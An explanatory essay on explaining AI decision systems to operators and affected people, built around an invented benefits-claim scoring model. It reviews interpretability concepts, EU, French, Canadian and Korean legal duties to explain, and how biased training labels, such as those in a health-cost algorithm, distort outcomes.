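# Explaining how AI systems are trained and how they decide, so that operators and citizens can challenge them

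## What must be explained, to whom, and for what purpose

Explainable artificial intelligence is a field that studies how people can understand the outputs of AI systems, especially those that derived their rules from data. Banks, hospitals and public authorities use such systems to estimate who will repay a loan, who will fall ill or whose benefit claim contains an error. The system uses facts about a person to produce a score or a recommendation, and an official usually decides what to do with it. Many of these systems are opaque. Beisbart (2026) writes in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* that even computer scientists struggle to understand why a system produced a certain output from a given input.

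Courts, agencies and employers assume that somebody can account for a decision. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that systems in high-stakes settings "must be interpretable by human operators". Nobody has settled what that requires, and the answer depends on what is being explained, who receives the explanation, and what that person has to do next.

### A benefits office that scores claims

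Consider an invented benefits office with a model that selects claims for investigation. The model has three inputs, each either 0 or 1: L stands for late income reports, A for a recent change of address and H for a shared household. It computes

f = 10 + 20L + 10A + 30AH

and the office refers a claim for investigation if f is 50 or more. The last term adds its 30 points only when A and H are both 1. One claimant has L = A = H = 1, scores 10 + 20 + 10 + 30 = 70, and receives notice of an investigation. With so few inputs, one can write out every score the model can give:

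| Recent change of address | Shared household | Score without late reports | Score with late reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 10 | 30 |
| no | yes | 10 | 30 |
| yes | no | 20 | 40 |
| yes | yes | 50 | 70 |

Only claimants who have moved and share a household reach a score of 50. Late reports add 20 points to a score but never change whether a claimant is referred.

A developer fitted this formula to past claims instead of writing it by hand. The method was supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict a label, the recorded outcome of each past case. Here the label was the result of an investigation, so it exists only for claims that somebody chose to investigate. Suppose investigators used to look into movers in shared households only after a tip-off. Those files would contain many irregularities, and training would put a heavy weight on the combination of A and H. The records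 would not show how many other movers in shared households had claims without irregularities, because nobody checked them.

### Training method, decision criteria, single output

The office must therefore explain three things. The first is the training method, which includes the data, labels, objective, selection steps and updates that produced the formula. The second is the decision criteria, which are the inputs, weights, rules and threshold used to score any claim and determine whether it is referred. The third is the single output, which is this claimant's score of 70 and the referral that followed.

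A good account of one can leave the others unexplained. An official who can add up 10 + 20 + 10 + 30 learns nothing from the sum about tip-offs, and needs the whole table to see that late reports never decide a referral. Even a full and honest history of the investigation files does not contain this claimant's score.

The Royal Society's *Explainable AI* (2019), a policy briefing from the UK's national academy of sciences, lists much the same things users may want to examine: which data a system used, where they came from and why they were chosen; how the model works; and why it gave a particular output. *Interpretability requirements*, Ward's guidance for a University of York programme on the safety of autonomous systems, adds the logic of the whole system around the model. In the benefits office, that would include what staff do once a claim comes up for investigation. Researchers usually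 call an account of the general criteria "global" and an account of one output "local". Neither term covers the training method, which is perhaps one reason people forget it.

Explaining a model's decision can require explaining how its training data came about. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others. The pattern in the data was real. Asthma patients had died less often because hospitals had treated them more aggressively, and a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have taken that treatment away. A doctor could easily see from the model that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but would have to know how hospitals had treated the patients in the training data to understand why.

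### Who asks, and what for

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) argues that a system needs no explanation if its errors have no serious consequences, or if it has been used long enough in practice that people trust it. It gives the sorting of post by postal code as an example. The paper traces the need for explanation to incompleteness, which means that the problem developers set the machine leaves out something people care about. It distinguishes this from ordinary uncertainty, which can be measured. For example, developers might optimise a clinical system for cholesterol control and ignore whether patients will stick to the treatment. The benefits office has a similar gap, because it cares about wrong payments but its model predicts what investigators found where they looked.

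How much of that gap a person needs to see depends on their job. The operator is the official who uses the output and may act on it, question it or set it aside. (EU law calls the official's organisation the "deployer" and whoever developed and supplied the system the "provider".) Suppose that A = 1 in the claimant's record only because a clerk once corrected the spelling of a street name. An operator who knows that the score counted a change of address can open the file, find the mistake and work out that the claim should have scored 30. The operator may also have to give the claimant written reasons, which requires a different kind of text from a line of arithmetic.

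The claimant, as the affected person, knows better than anyone in the office whether a move took place, but can use that knowledge only if someone tells them that the address was a factor in the referral. They can then contest the referral, which means claiming that it is wrong and seeking to have it corrected. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes this from recourse, in which the person accepts the decision as correct and looks for a way to obtain a different one.

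An internal or external auditor examines the system over many claims, because no single file could show whether the 30 points on A and H reflect real irregularities or old tip-offs. To find out, the auditor needs the decision criteria, the training method and, if the office will pay for them, investigations of claims that nobody had any reason to suspect.

Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that global understanding suits the search for bias, while local understanding suits a person who needs a justification for one decision. They add that someone making a decision at a bedside has little time to study an explanation, whereas someone looking for discrimination may spend hours on it. They offer these as hypotheses to test. The Royal Society makes a similar distinction, with local explanations for users and global ones for developers. But operators need global explanations too. An official who sees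 only a local explanation for each claim might handle hundreds of files that contain late reports without noticing that late reports don't affect the decision.

Some evidence suggests that the public also judges explanations by their use. The Royal Society's briefing describes citizens' juries that the UK's data protection regulator and a patient-safety research centre in Manchester commissioned in 2018. The jurors weighed explanation against accuracy in four settings: diagnosing strokes, shortlisting job applicants, matching kidney donors with recipients, and selecting offenders for rehabilitation. They gave explanation a high priority in some settings and put accuracy first in others. In their discussions, they treated explanation as more important when a person would need it to challenge a decision or change their own behaviour. Because the cases were imagined, the jurors' preferences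 do not show whether an explanation would have helped anybody to win a challenge.

### How a decision arose, and whether it is right

Suppose the address is correct after all and the office tells the claimant exactly how the 70 came about. The claimant can still ask why moving into a shared flat should count against anyone. The answer to that question would be a justification. An explanation, as *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) defines it, describes how a decision-maker got from a particular set of inputs to a particular conclusion. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) says a justification gives reasons that aim to make the decision acceptable. But a cleverly worded letter might make a bad decision acceptable, so anyone who wants to correct errors will prefer the stricter sense in *The Case Against Explainability*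 (2023), where a justification has to show why the decision is right and just.

*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) describes a hypothetical algorithm that can be explained perfectly but not justified. The algorithm is simple and fully transparent, and it manages the queue for donated organs. It relies on factors that society accepts and weighs them properly, except that driving a red sports car cuts a patient's likelihood of a fair allocation by a tenth. People who see how the algorithm works have reason to trust it less.

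However, Babic and colleagues also argue that a reliable and justifiable model can earn trust even if nobody can explain it. They compare this to paracetamol, which people trust because they trust the trials and institutions that back medicines, although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain. Muralidharan and Savulescu likewise hold that justifiability serves several goals, including contestability, better than access to an algorithm's inner workings does.

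This argument is more convincing for a model than for a single case. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) applies justification to the use of a model as a whole, for everyone it might affect, and makes developers and authorities responsible for showing that the model is reliable, since ordinary people lack the expertise. Even if the benefits office has done all this without fault, the claimant with the corrected street name still faces a wrongful investigation, and no trial of the model would have exposed that error. Somebody has to learn that the address affected the decision. Muralidharan and Savulescu could answer that, by their own definition, a justification must show why the algorithm's decision is correct, so a false input would count against it. But then the justification has to include much of the explanation.

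In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and what supports it. He reads the EU's right to explanation as covering a legal justification as well as a technical account. He argues that technical explanations often give consumers nothing they can act on, but he bases this on legal analysis and his experience of building such systems, not on a controlled test. His own survey of the techniques is more favourable, since an applicant who learns that a lender's model counted age has an argument to take to court. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) finds a related distinction in administrative law, between whether an authority gave adequate reasons and whether it decided correctly. The benefits office, for example, might have good grounds for an investigation but never record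 them, or it might fully record bad grounds.

### The basic vocabulary

Much of the technical vocabulary goes back to two early papers. Lipton found that researchers were calling models "interpretable" without agreeing on what the word meant. He sorted their techniques into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post hoc explanation, which draws information from a model after it has been trained. Doshi-Velez and Kim defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something to a human in understandable terms. They proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as whether a doctor or an official finds more errors with their help.

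An interpretable model is one whose decision criteria a person can read and apply directly. The benefits formula qualifies, since an official can reproduce any score by hand. Lipton calls this simulatability. He distinguishes it from decomposability, where each input and weight has an intuitive meaning, and from algorithmic transparency, where a person understands the training procedure well enough to prove, for example, that it will arrive at a unique solution. A model's size matters as well as its type, because a decision tree can grow so deep that a compact neural network (a model made of layers of simple calculations) would be more transparent. Readable weights can also mislead. In Lipton's example, a model may link vaccination with a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether it also has inputs for old age and infancy.

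A post hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run after the model is complete. The procedure may give each input a share of the output (an attribution) or name a small change to the inputs that would have altered the decision (a counterfactual explanation). This lets the developer keep a complex model and its accuracy, but the weakness is that the explanation is separate from the model. One common technique fits a simple linear model around a single case. Babic and colleagues compare the result to a straight line that touches a curve. The line is close to the curve at that point but cannot follow it everywhere, so the explanation given to one loan applicant may not hold for the next.

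We must therefore ask whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what the model computed. A plausible explanation can be unfaithful. If the office told the claimant that it was investigating because of late income reports, the reports would indeed have been late and most readers would find the reason sensible. But the claim would have scored 50 without them and the office would still have referred it, so the claimant would contest the wrong thing. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose actions and another, trained on human players' explanations, explained them in words. Those explanations could be plausible without describing how the system chose. He notes that people also give misleading explanations, as when a university credits an applicant's "leadership" and the word disguises discrimination.

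Authors still use these terms in different ways. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps Lipton's three levels of transparency but still calls interpretability ill-defined, and *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) notes that AI research has not converged on definitions of explanation and justification. CSET treats interpretability and explainability as two names for one thing. Górski calls a model interpretable if a person well versed in machine learning could in principle understand it. A definition cited in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) instead requires the output to make sense to an expert in the subject, in that subject's own concepts. In a benefits office, the choice between these two definitions determines whether a data scientist or a caseworker judges if the system meets the standard. The term "operator" is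 also ambiguous. Górski uses it for the organisation that deploys a system, whereas CSET's "human operators" are people who need to check that the system works as intended.

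## What laws and court rulings require

The EU's AI Act gives "operator" yet another meaning. Article 3(8) uses the word for providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces this definition with the latest changes marked. These operators are usually organisations. The Act refers separately to the official who uses a system's output, as one of the "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned". The duty to make a system understandable to this official is therefore mostly owed by one organisation to another.

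The heaviest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include certain products with safety risks, such as medical devices, and systems with uses listed in Annex III. The list covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The benefits office's model only selects claims for investigation, so it is arguable whether the list covers it. We will assume that it does.

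The model must also be an "AI system", which the Act defines as a system that infers from its inputs how to generate an output. The recitals exclude software that only applies rules people wrote. If officials had chosen the numbers 10, 20, 10 and 30, the same formula would probably fall outside the Act, although the claimant would still score 70 and face the same investigation.

### What an overseer must be able to do

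Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately, according to the European Commission's *Article 13* page. Providers must also supply instructions for use that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk.

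The requirements are weaker for the parts of the instructions that come closest to an explanation. The provider must describe the system's technical means of explaining its output, and help deployers interpret that output, only "where applicable". It must give information about the training data only "when appropriate", and the clause offers specifications for the input data as an alternative. The provider of the benefits model might therefore describe the format of L, A and H and leave out the tip-offs. However, if it knew the old tip-offs had distorted the labels, it would have trouble defending that omission, because the duty to disclose known risks to fundamental rights has no such qualifier.

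Article 13 does not expressly require the provider to hand over the decision criteria. An office might be able to interpret a score of 70 without them, depending on what "interpret" means. An official who knows the threshold can tell that the claim is above it, but needs the formula to tell that the address raised the score above the threshold.

Article 14 turns from the deployer to the people who watch over the system. On the European Commission's *Article 14* page, paragraph 4 requires the provider to supply the system in such a way that these people can do the following:

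- (a) Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and address anomalies. In the benefits office, they would need to know that the labels came only from claims somebody had chosen to investigate. They would also need to notice if a change to the address database suddenly marked thousands of claimants as movers.
- (b) Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on what a system produces. This concerns the officials' own habits, and even a perfect account of the formula would not supply it.
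- (c) Interpret the output correctly. A score of 70 means that a claim is 20 points above the threshold for referral. It does not mean that there is a 70 per cent chance of an error in the claim, although an official could easily read it that way. The provision tells overseers to take account of the interpretation tools available, but it does not require the provider to build any.
- (d) Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output. An official who discovers that the "move" was a corrected street name must be able to cancel the referral.
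- (e) Intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a safe halt, through a stop button or something similar. For the benefits office, this would mean suspending all scoring until somebody had repaired the address data.

Only point (c) is about reading a single output. Point (a) requires knowledge of the whole system, which in the benefits office has to include some knowledge of how it was trained. Points (d) and (e) give officials powers, but these are of little use to officials who cannot tell when to use them. For example, an official who may override any referral but sees only the number 70 has no reason to override that referral.

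How much the provider has to achieve is open to argument. Paragraph 4 requires it to "enable" the overseers, and only "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider could claim to have done this with a good manual and a working override, even if no official ever caught an error. But paragraph 1 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and under paragraph 2 oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. On that reading, a manual that officials cannot use would not be enough. This reading fits the article's purpose better, but it is much harder to enforce without an agreed way to measure effectiveness.

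In one case the Act does prescribe a specific procedure. A deployer may not act on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that picks faces out of a crowd, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. An auditor could check for two signatures, but these wouldn't prove that either person understood why the system produced the match. EU or national law can drop the two-person requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate.

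Under Article 26, the deployer itself must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. Article 14 gives an official who lacks these things no individual right to them. However, the official could complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, points out that anyone with grounds to think somebody has infringed the Act can do so.

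### Later dates and missing standards

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed these duties, including those in Articles 13 and 14. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of the product they belong to. Many papers still give August 2026 as the start date.

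A benefits office may have longer than that. If its system is already in service when the duties begin, the Act applies only once someone significantly changes the system's design. Even without such a change, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An unchanged scoring model from 2026 could therefore run for almost four years before Article 14's human oversight requirements applied to it.

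The same regulation weakened the duty of providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among their staff. They must now take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The legislators reasoned that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened small firms. Article 26 still requires competent overseers for high-risk systems, but the stricter general duty would have applied to officials in the years before that requirement takes effect.

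The legislators gave the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the postponement. A harmonised standard is a specification that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the law. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one on logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1). In July 2026 the legislators still described the standards for high-risk systems as delayed, along with the alternative guidance and the national authorities meant to supervise compliance.

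These standards matter more here than in most product law, because Articles 13 and 14 depend on words such as "sufficiently", "appropriate" and "effectively". A standard could define these words through tests, for example by requiring a provider to show that trained officials read a sample of outputs correctly. It could instead require a list of documents, which would be easier to check but would reveal less about whether anyone understood them. The Commission must also write guidelines on how to apply Articles 8 to 15, the same requirements the standards cover.

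### A military version

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In February 2020 the US Defense Department adopted its own five ethical principles for AI, one of which is that its systems should be "traceable". Under this principle, relevant personnel should have "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods" that apply to the department's AI. The principle also calls for transparent and auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation.

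This principle goes further than Article 14 in one respect, because it expressly covers the development process and the data sources. An analyst who receives a list of possible targets should have some idea of how the developers trained the system that produced it. The principle is weaker in other respects. The department owes the duty to itself, under a policy it can change, and the people affected by a decision have no part in it. The word "appropriate" is also as open to interpretation here as it is in the EU's text.

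The department's 2023 Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, used language close to "interpretable to operators". It required the interface between people and such weapons to be readily understandable to trained operators, give them transparent feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. But a person can understand an interface while knowing nothing about the model behind it. A clear display of the score 70, with a clear button to cancel the referral, would satisfy this kind of requirement even if nobody in the office had seen the formula.

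### Systems that change their own criteria

Two courts have gone beyond requiring explanations and have ruled out some systems altogether. One is the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) on a Belgian human rights group's challenge to the collection of air passengers' booking data. Under an EU directive, airlines send these data to a police unit in each member state, which compares them with databases of wanted people and with "pre-determined criteria". According to the Commission's account, quoted by the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2023), the unit uses these criteria to pick out passengers who match an abstract profile, in order to find people whom the police do not yet know about.

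The Court upheld the directive but read it narrowly. Because the directive requires the assessment criteria to be "pre-determined", the Court ruled that the police may not use a self-learning system that can change the assessment process, in particular the criteria and their weights, without human intervention or review.

The Court's second argument was about opacity. The directive requires an official to review every match individually. This review matters because, according to the judgment, officials rejected at least five out of every six people whom the automated comparison picked out in 2018 and 2019. The Court thought that self-learning technology could defeat the review, because it might be impossible to understand why a program had produced a match. Passengers might then also lose their right to an effective remedy, especially if they wanted to argue that the result was discriminatory.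 *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* (2023) examines how the Court assessed the risk that profiling would discriminate.

The French Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews whether statutes comply with the constitution, had set a similar limit four years earlier. Its decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018 concerned a law that let public authorities take some individual decisions by algorithm alone. The senators who challenged the law argued that authorities would give up their power to make rules if an algorithm could learn its own rules. The Conseil replied that the law allowed an algorithm to assess a person's situation only under rules and criteria the authority had defined in advance.

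It then concluded that an authority must understand and control the algorithm, and any changes to it, well enough to explain to the person in detail and in an intelligible form how it handled their case. The authority therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

Most models in use today stay fixed while they run, because a developer trains them once, freezes the weights and replaces them from time to time. Four versions of the benefits model show how far the two rulings would extend, assuming for now that both governed it.

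Both rulings exclude a version of the system that refits its weights every night on the latest investigation results without anyone looking at the new weights. The combination of A and H might add 30 points on Monday and 45 on Thursday, and an official who later tried to explain Monday's referral would no longer have the criteria that produced it.

The frozen formula from the example, at the other extreme, cannot change itself, and anyone can read it, so the plain wording of both rulings allows the office to use it. But training produced the 30 extra points for movers in shared households, and no official chose them. Verfassungsblog calls the Court's statement ambiguous on this point and reads it as implying that police may use machine learning to set the criteria only under very strict conditions. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the judgment, likewise describes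 the passage as limiting the use of self-learning algorithms to develop criteria, a step that comes before applying them.

The wording supports a narrower reading. The Court excluded systems that can change the criteria "without human intervention or review". If it had meant to exclude every criterion derived from data, it would not have needed those words. An office that reads the fitted formula, considers whether it makes sense and then adopts it has determined its criteria in advance, even if the numbers came from data.

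In the third version, a developer retrains the model every year and a manager approves it. Whether this meets the courts' requirements depends on what the approval involves. A manager who looks at the table of scores can ask why movers in shared households do so badly. A manager who sees only that accuracy has risen by a percentage point has formally validated the new model but cannot say what criteria the office now uses. Neither court specified how thorough the review has to be.

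The hardest case is a frozen neural network with millions of weights. In the EU judgment, the Court worded its ban around self-modification, and a frozen network does not modify itself. Yet the Court's argument about opacity applies in full, since an official may be as unable to explain a match from a frozen network as one from a network that is still learning. Because the Court used opacity to support that ban, it is a weaker basis for excluding a model that is merely hard to understand. The French decision deals with this case more directly. The authority's duty to explain in detail applies whether or not the model changes, so an authority that cannot explain its frozen network cannot meet that duty.

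Both rulings are also limited in scope. The Court was interpreting a directive on passenger data that contains the word "pre-determined", which other statutes may not contain. The French limit applies to decisions based solely on an algorithm, so it would not protect a claimant if a benefits official actually decided each referral.

### What an affected person may ask under data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights against the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process their data. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A controller may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the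 person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences of the processing.

For years lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR's right to "meaningful information about the logic" of an automated decision amounted to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered that question in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, on 27 February 2025. As *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) recounts, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract that would have cost her 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, even though her credit score was good. An Austrian court found, in a final decision, that the agency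 had infringed the GDPR by withholding meaningful information about the logic. When CK tried to have that decision enforced, a second court needed to know what the agency had to tell her, and it referred the question to the Court of Justice.

The Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of how the automated process worked and of the result it reached about her. Datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes the Court's requirement that the controller explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise, intelligible and easily accessible form. IDPC, the Maltese data protection authority, reports that the person must also be able to understand which of their personal data the controller used.

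A complex mathematical formula alone does not meet this standard, nor does a detailed description of every computational step, because most people could not follow either. The Court suggested that a controller might instead tell the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which the Court did not make compulsory.

How much an explanation must contain depends on its purpose. CK needed hers to use her rights under Article 22, which include contesting the decision. If the benefits office owed its claimant the same explanation, it could write that it had used three facts (late income reports, a recent change of address and a shared household) and that without the change of address the claim would have scored 30 and not been referred. The claimant would then know to challenge the supposed move. The letter should also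 say that the late reports made no difference to the referral.

This letter explains how the decision criteria applied to one person and gives the single output. It does not describe the training method, and the judgment probably does not require it to. The Court's wording concerns how the controller used this person's data to obtain a result, whereas the tip-offs concern other people's files from years before. A claimant arguing that the weight on shared households was itself unjustified would need information that this right does not clearly provide.

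In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally excluded access where it would endanger a business secret. A&O Shearman's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* explains that a controller claiming protection must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The person may still not receive all the information, and few people would go through this procedure over a phone contract.

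Under the simpler rule in the French decision of 2018, an authority may not use an algorithm as the sole basis for a decision if it cannot disclose how the algorithm works without breaching a protected secret. Secrecy therefore restricts what the authority may do, and the citizen does not have to litigate over it. The European approach also has to cover private companies, which is one reason a flat prohibition would have been harder to justify there.

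Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an office might try to avoid it by having an official sign every referral. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court made this harder by holding that a score itself counts as an automated decision if whoever receives it draws strongly on it. Signatures would therefore probably not take the benefits office outside Article 22 if its officials nearly always follow the score. It is less certain that an investigation affects the claimant significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. National law may also restrict the right of access for certain public purposes, including social security.

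### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act fills part of this gap because it also covers decisions that are not fully automated. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, it applies to decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person may obtain from the deployer a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

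To explain the system's role, the deployer would tell the claimant that a score of 50 or more triggers a referral. The "main elements of the decision" ought to include the address and the shared household. But unlike the GDPR, the text does not mention the logic of the system, so a cautious deployer might give only the official's reasons and a sentence saying that software had assisted. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. The Act's recitals support this by describing the explanation as a basis on which people can exercise their rights. An explanation that left out the address would not enable the claimant to challenge the decision effectively.

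The right does not cover safety components of critical infrastructure, such as road traffic systems and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. EU or national law can restrict it further. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so someone in CK's position would have to rely on the GDPR.

It is unclear when Article 86 begins to apply. *Enlightenment 4.0* (Sozialministerium, 2025), a consumer manual from the Austrian social ministry, gives 2 August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744 later amended the AI Act but kept that as the general date. It postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. On a plain reading, people have therefore had this right since 2 August 2026.

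But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and legislators have postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A deployer could argue that no system will count as high-risk until December 2027. A claimant could reply that Annex III is already part of the Act and that anyone can read its list. The transitional rule for older systems limits the application of "this Regulation" as a whole. If that includes Article 86, a claimant whose benefits office keeps its old model unchanged might have to wait until August 2030. The new dates leave both questions open, so a court may have to decide them.

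### Canada and South Korea include the training data

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has, since 2019, bound federal departments that use software to make administrative decisions or to support the officials who make them. Departments must assess each system's likely impact on a scale from I to IV, and their duties increase with the level. The government issued the directive to its own departments without needing Parliament to pass it, so it can change the directive more easily than a statute.

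A 2023 revision listed what a meaningful explanation should contain when a department refuses someone a benefit or service: the system's role, the criteria it used to evaluate the person's data, its output and how to interpret it, and a justification of the decision, including the main factors behind it. Where applicable, the explanation should also describe the training data, where they came from and how they were collected. An office that followed this list honestly would have to tell the claimant that the model was trained on past investigations. The claimant, or more likely a lawyer or advice charity, could then ask how the office had chosen which cases to investigate.

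South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also covers training data. Article 34 requires businesses that offer "high-impact" AI to prepare and carry out a plan for explaining the final result and the main criteria that led to it, and for giving an overview of the training data. Article 3 adds, as a general principle, that affected people should be able to obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria and principles behind a result.

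The Korean duty applies only as far as explanation is technically feasible, so a business whose model nobody can explain owes less than a business with a simple one. This gives businesses no reason to choose simple models. The French decision creates the opposite incentive, because an authority that can't explain an algorithm may not let it decide alone. A legislator who prefers the Korean approach would say that it leaves room for accurate systems that happen to be complex. The strength of that argument depends on whether simple models are less accurate, which is an empirical question.

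### The rules compared

| Rule | Who owes the duty, and to whom | What the duty covers | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider to deployer | Interpreting outputs; accuracy and risks; training data "when appropriate" | Appropriate use |
| AI Act, Article 14(4) | Provider to deployer, for the benefit of overseers | Capacities and limits, outputs, power to override and stop | Preventing or reducing harm |
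| US "traceable" principle | Defense Department to its own personnel | Technology, development process, data sources, operation | Informed use and auditing |
| C-817/19, passenger data | Police units to passengers | No criteria that change without human intervention or review | Individual review and effective remedy |
| French decision 2018-765 DC | Public authority to the person | Detailed account of how the algorithm handled the case; no unsupervised rule changes | Keeping the authority in command of its rules |
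| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Controller to the person | Procedure and principles applied to the person's data | Contesting an automated decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer to the person | Role of the system; main elements of the decision | Exercising one's rights |
| Canada's directive | Federal department to the person | Criteria, output, justification, training data | Understanding a refusal and seeking a remedy |
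| South Korea's AI Basic Act, Article 34 | Business that offers the AI to its users and affected people | Result, main criteria, overview of training data | Safe and trustworthy use |

The rules differ on who has to explain what, but none specifies how to measure whether an explanation is good enough. They require it to be "meaningful", "clear", "appropriate" or "intelligible", without setting how many errors an official should be able to catch with its help or what share of recipients should be able to say what they would challenge. The Court of Justice came closest in C-203/22, because it ruled out two kinds of bad explanation and described one that might be good enough.

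*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the resulting choice for anyone enforcing Article 14. An inspector can work through a checklist, which is quick, but may then approve oversight that does not work. The inspector can instead test real overseers on real tasks, but this takes far more resources and has to be repeated for each setting. In the benefits office, an inspector using the checklist would record that officials have a manual, a training certificate and a button to cancel referrals. An inspector running a test would slip some claims with corrected street names into the officials' workload and count how many of those referrals they cancelled.

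## Explaining how a system was trained

An inspector can test whether officials notice false inputs by planting claims with corrected street names. This test would not reveal a mistake in the training, because the 30 extra points for movers in shared households also count against people whose records are correct. An official has to know where those points came from to challenge them.

Before a model scores its first claim, developers choose the label, collect past cases, define an objective, pick one model from several candidates and set a threshold. They later update the model from time to time. Any of these steps can introduce an error that nobody could find by reading the finished formula.

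### What the label records

The label in the benefits model records irregularities that investigators found, which are not the same as wrong payments. An irregularity may be a missing signature that cost the office nothing. The tip-offs can distort the label much more than this difference does.

Suppose 1,000 of the office's claimants had recently moved and lived in shared households. Investigators checked 100 of them, always after a tip-off, and found irregularities in 60 files, a rate of 60 per cent in the training data. If 45 of the 900 unchecked claims also had irregularities, the true rate for the group would be 105 in 1,000, or 10.5 per cent. Suppose the office also checked its other claimants at random and found irregularities in 10 per cent of files. Movers in shared households would then be about as reliable as everyone else, but the training data would make them look six times as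 risky.

Nobody in the office knows the figure of 45, because nobody opened those files. But officials who know that the labels came from tip-offs can ask for a review of 100 unchecked claims, chosen at random, which would find about five irregularities instead of 60. Otherwise, they will notice only that most of their referrals uncover no irregularity, and may blame the investigators.

### Health cost in place of health need

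Outside researchers can rarely examine the label and training data of a commercial system. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined both for an algorithm that American health systems use to find patients with complex health needs. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients whom the algorithm scored above the 97th percentile for a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. For patients above the 55th percentile, it asked their doctors to consider enrolling them.

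The developer had trained the algorithm to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, without using race as an input. Yet Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. This happened because hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients, by $1,801 per year compared with white patients who had the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including poorer access to care, discrimination and distrust of the health system.

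The algorithm was good at predicting costs. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, so a check against cost, the developer's label, would have found almost nothing wrong. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the model would have passed a conventional validity test, because cost is a reliable measure of how much care people use. The researchers found the fault only when they compared the scores with the patients' health.

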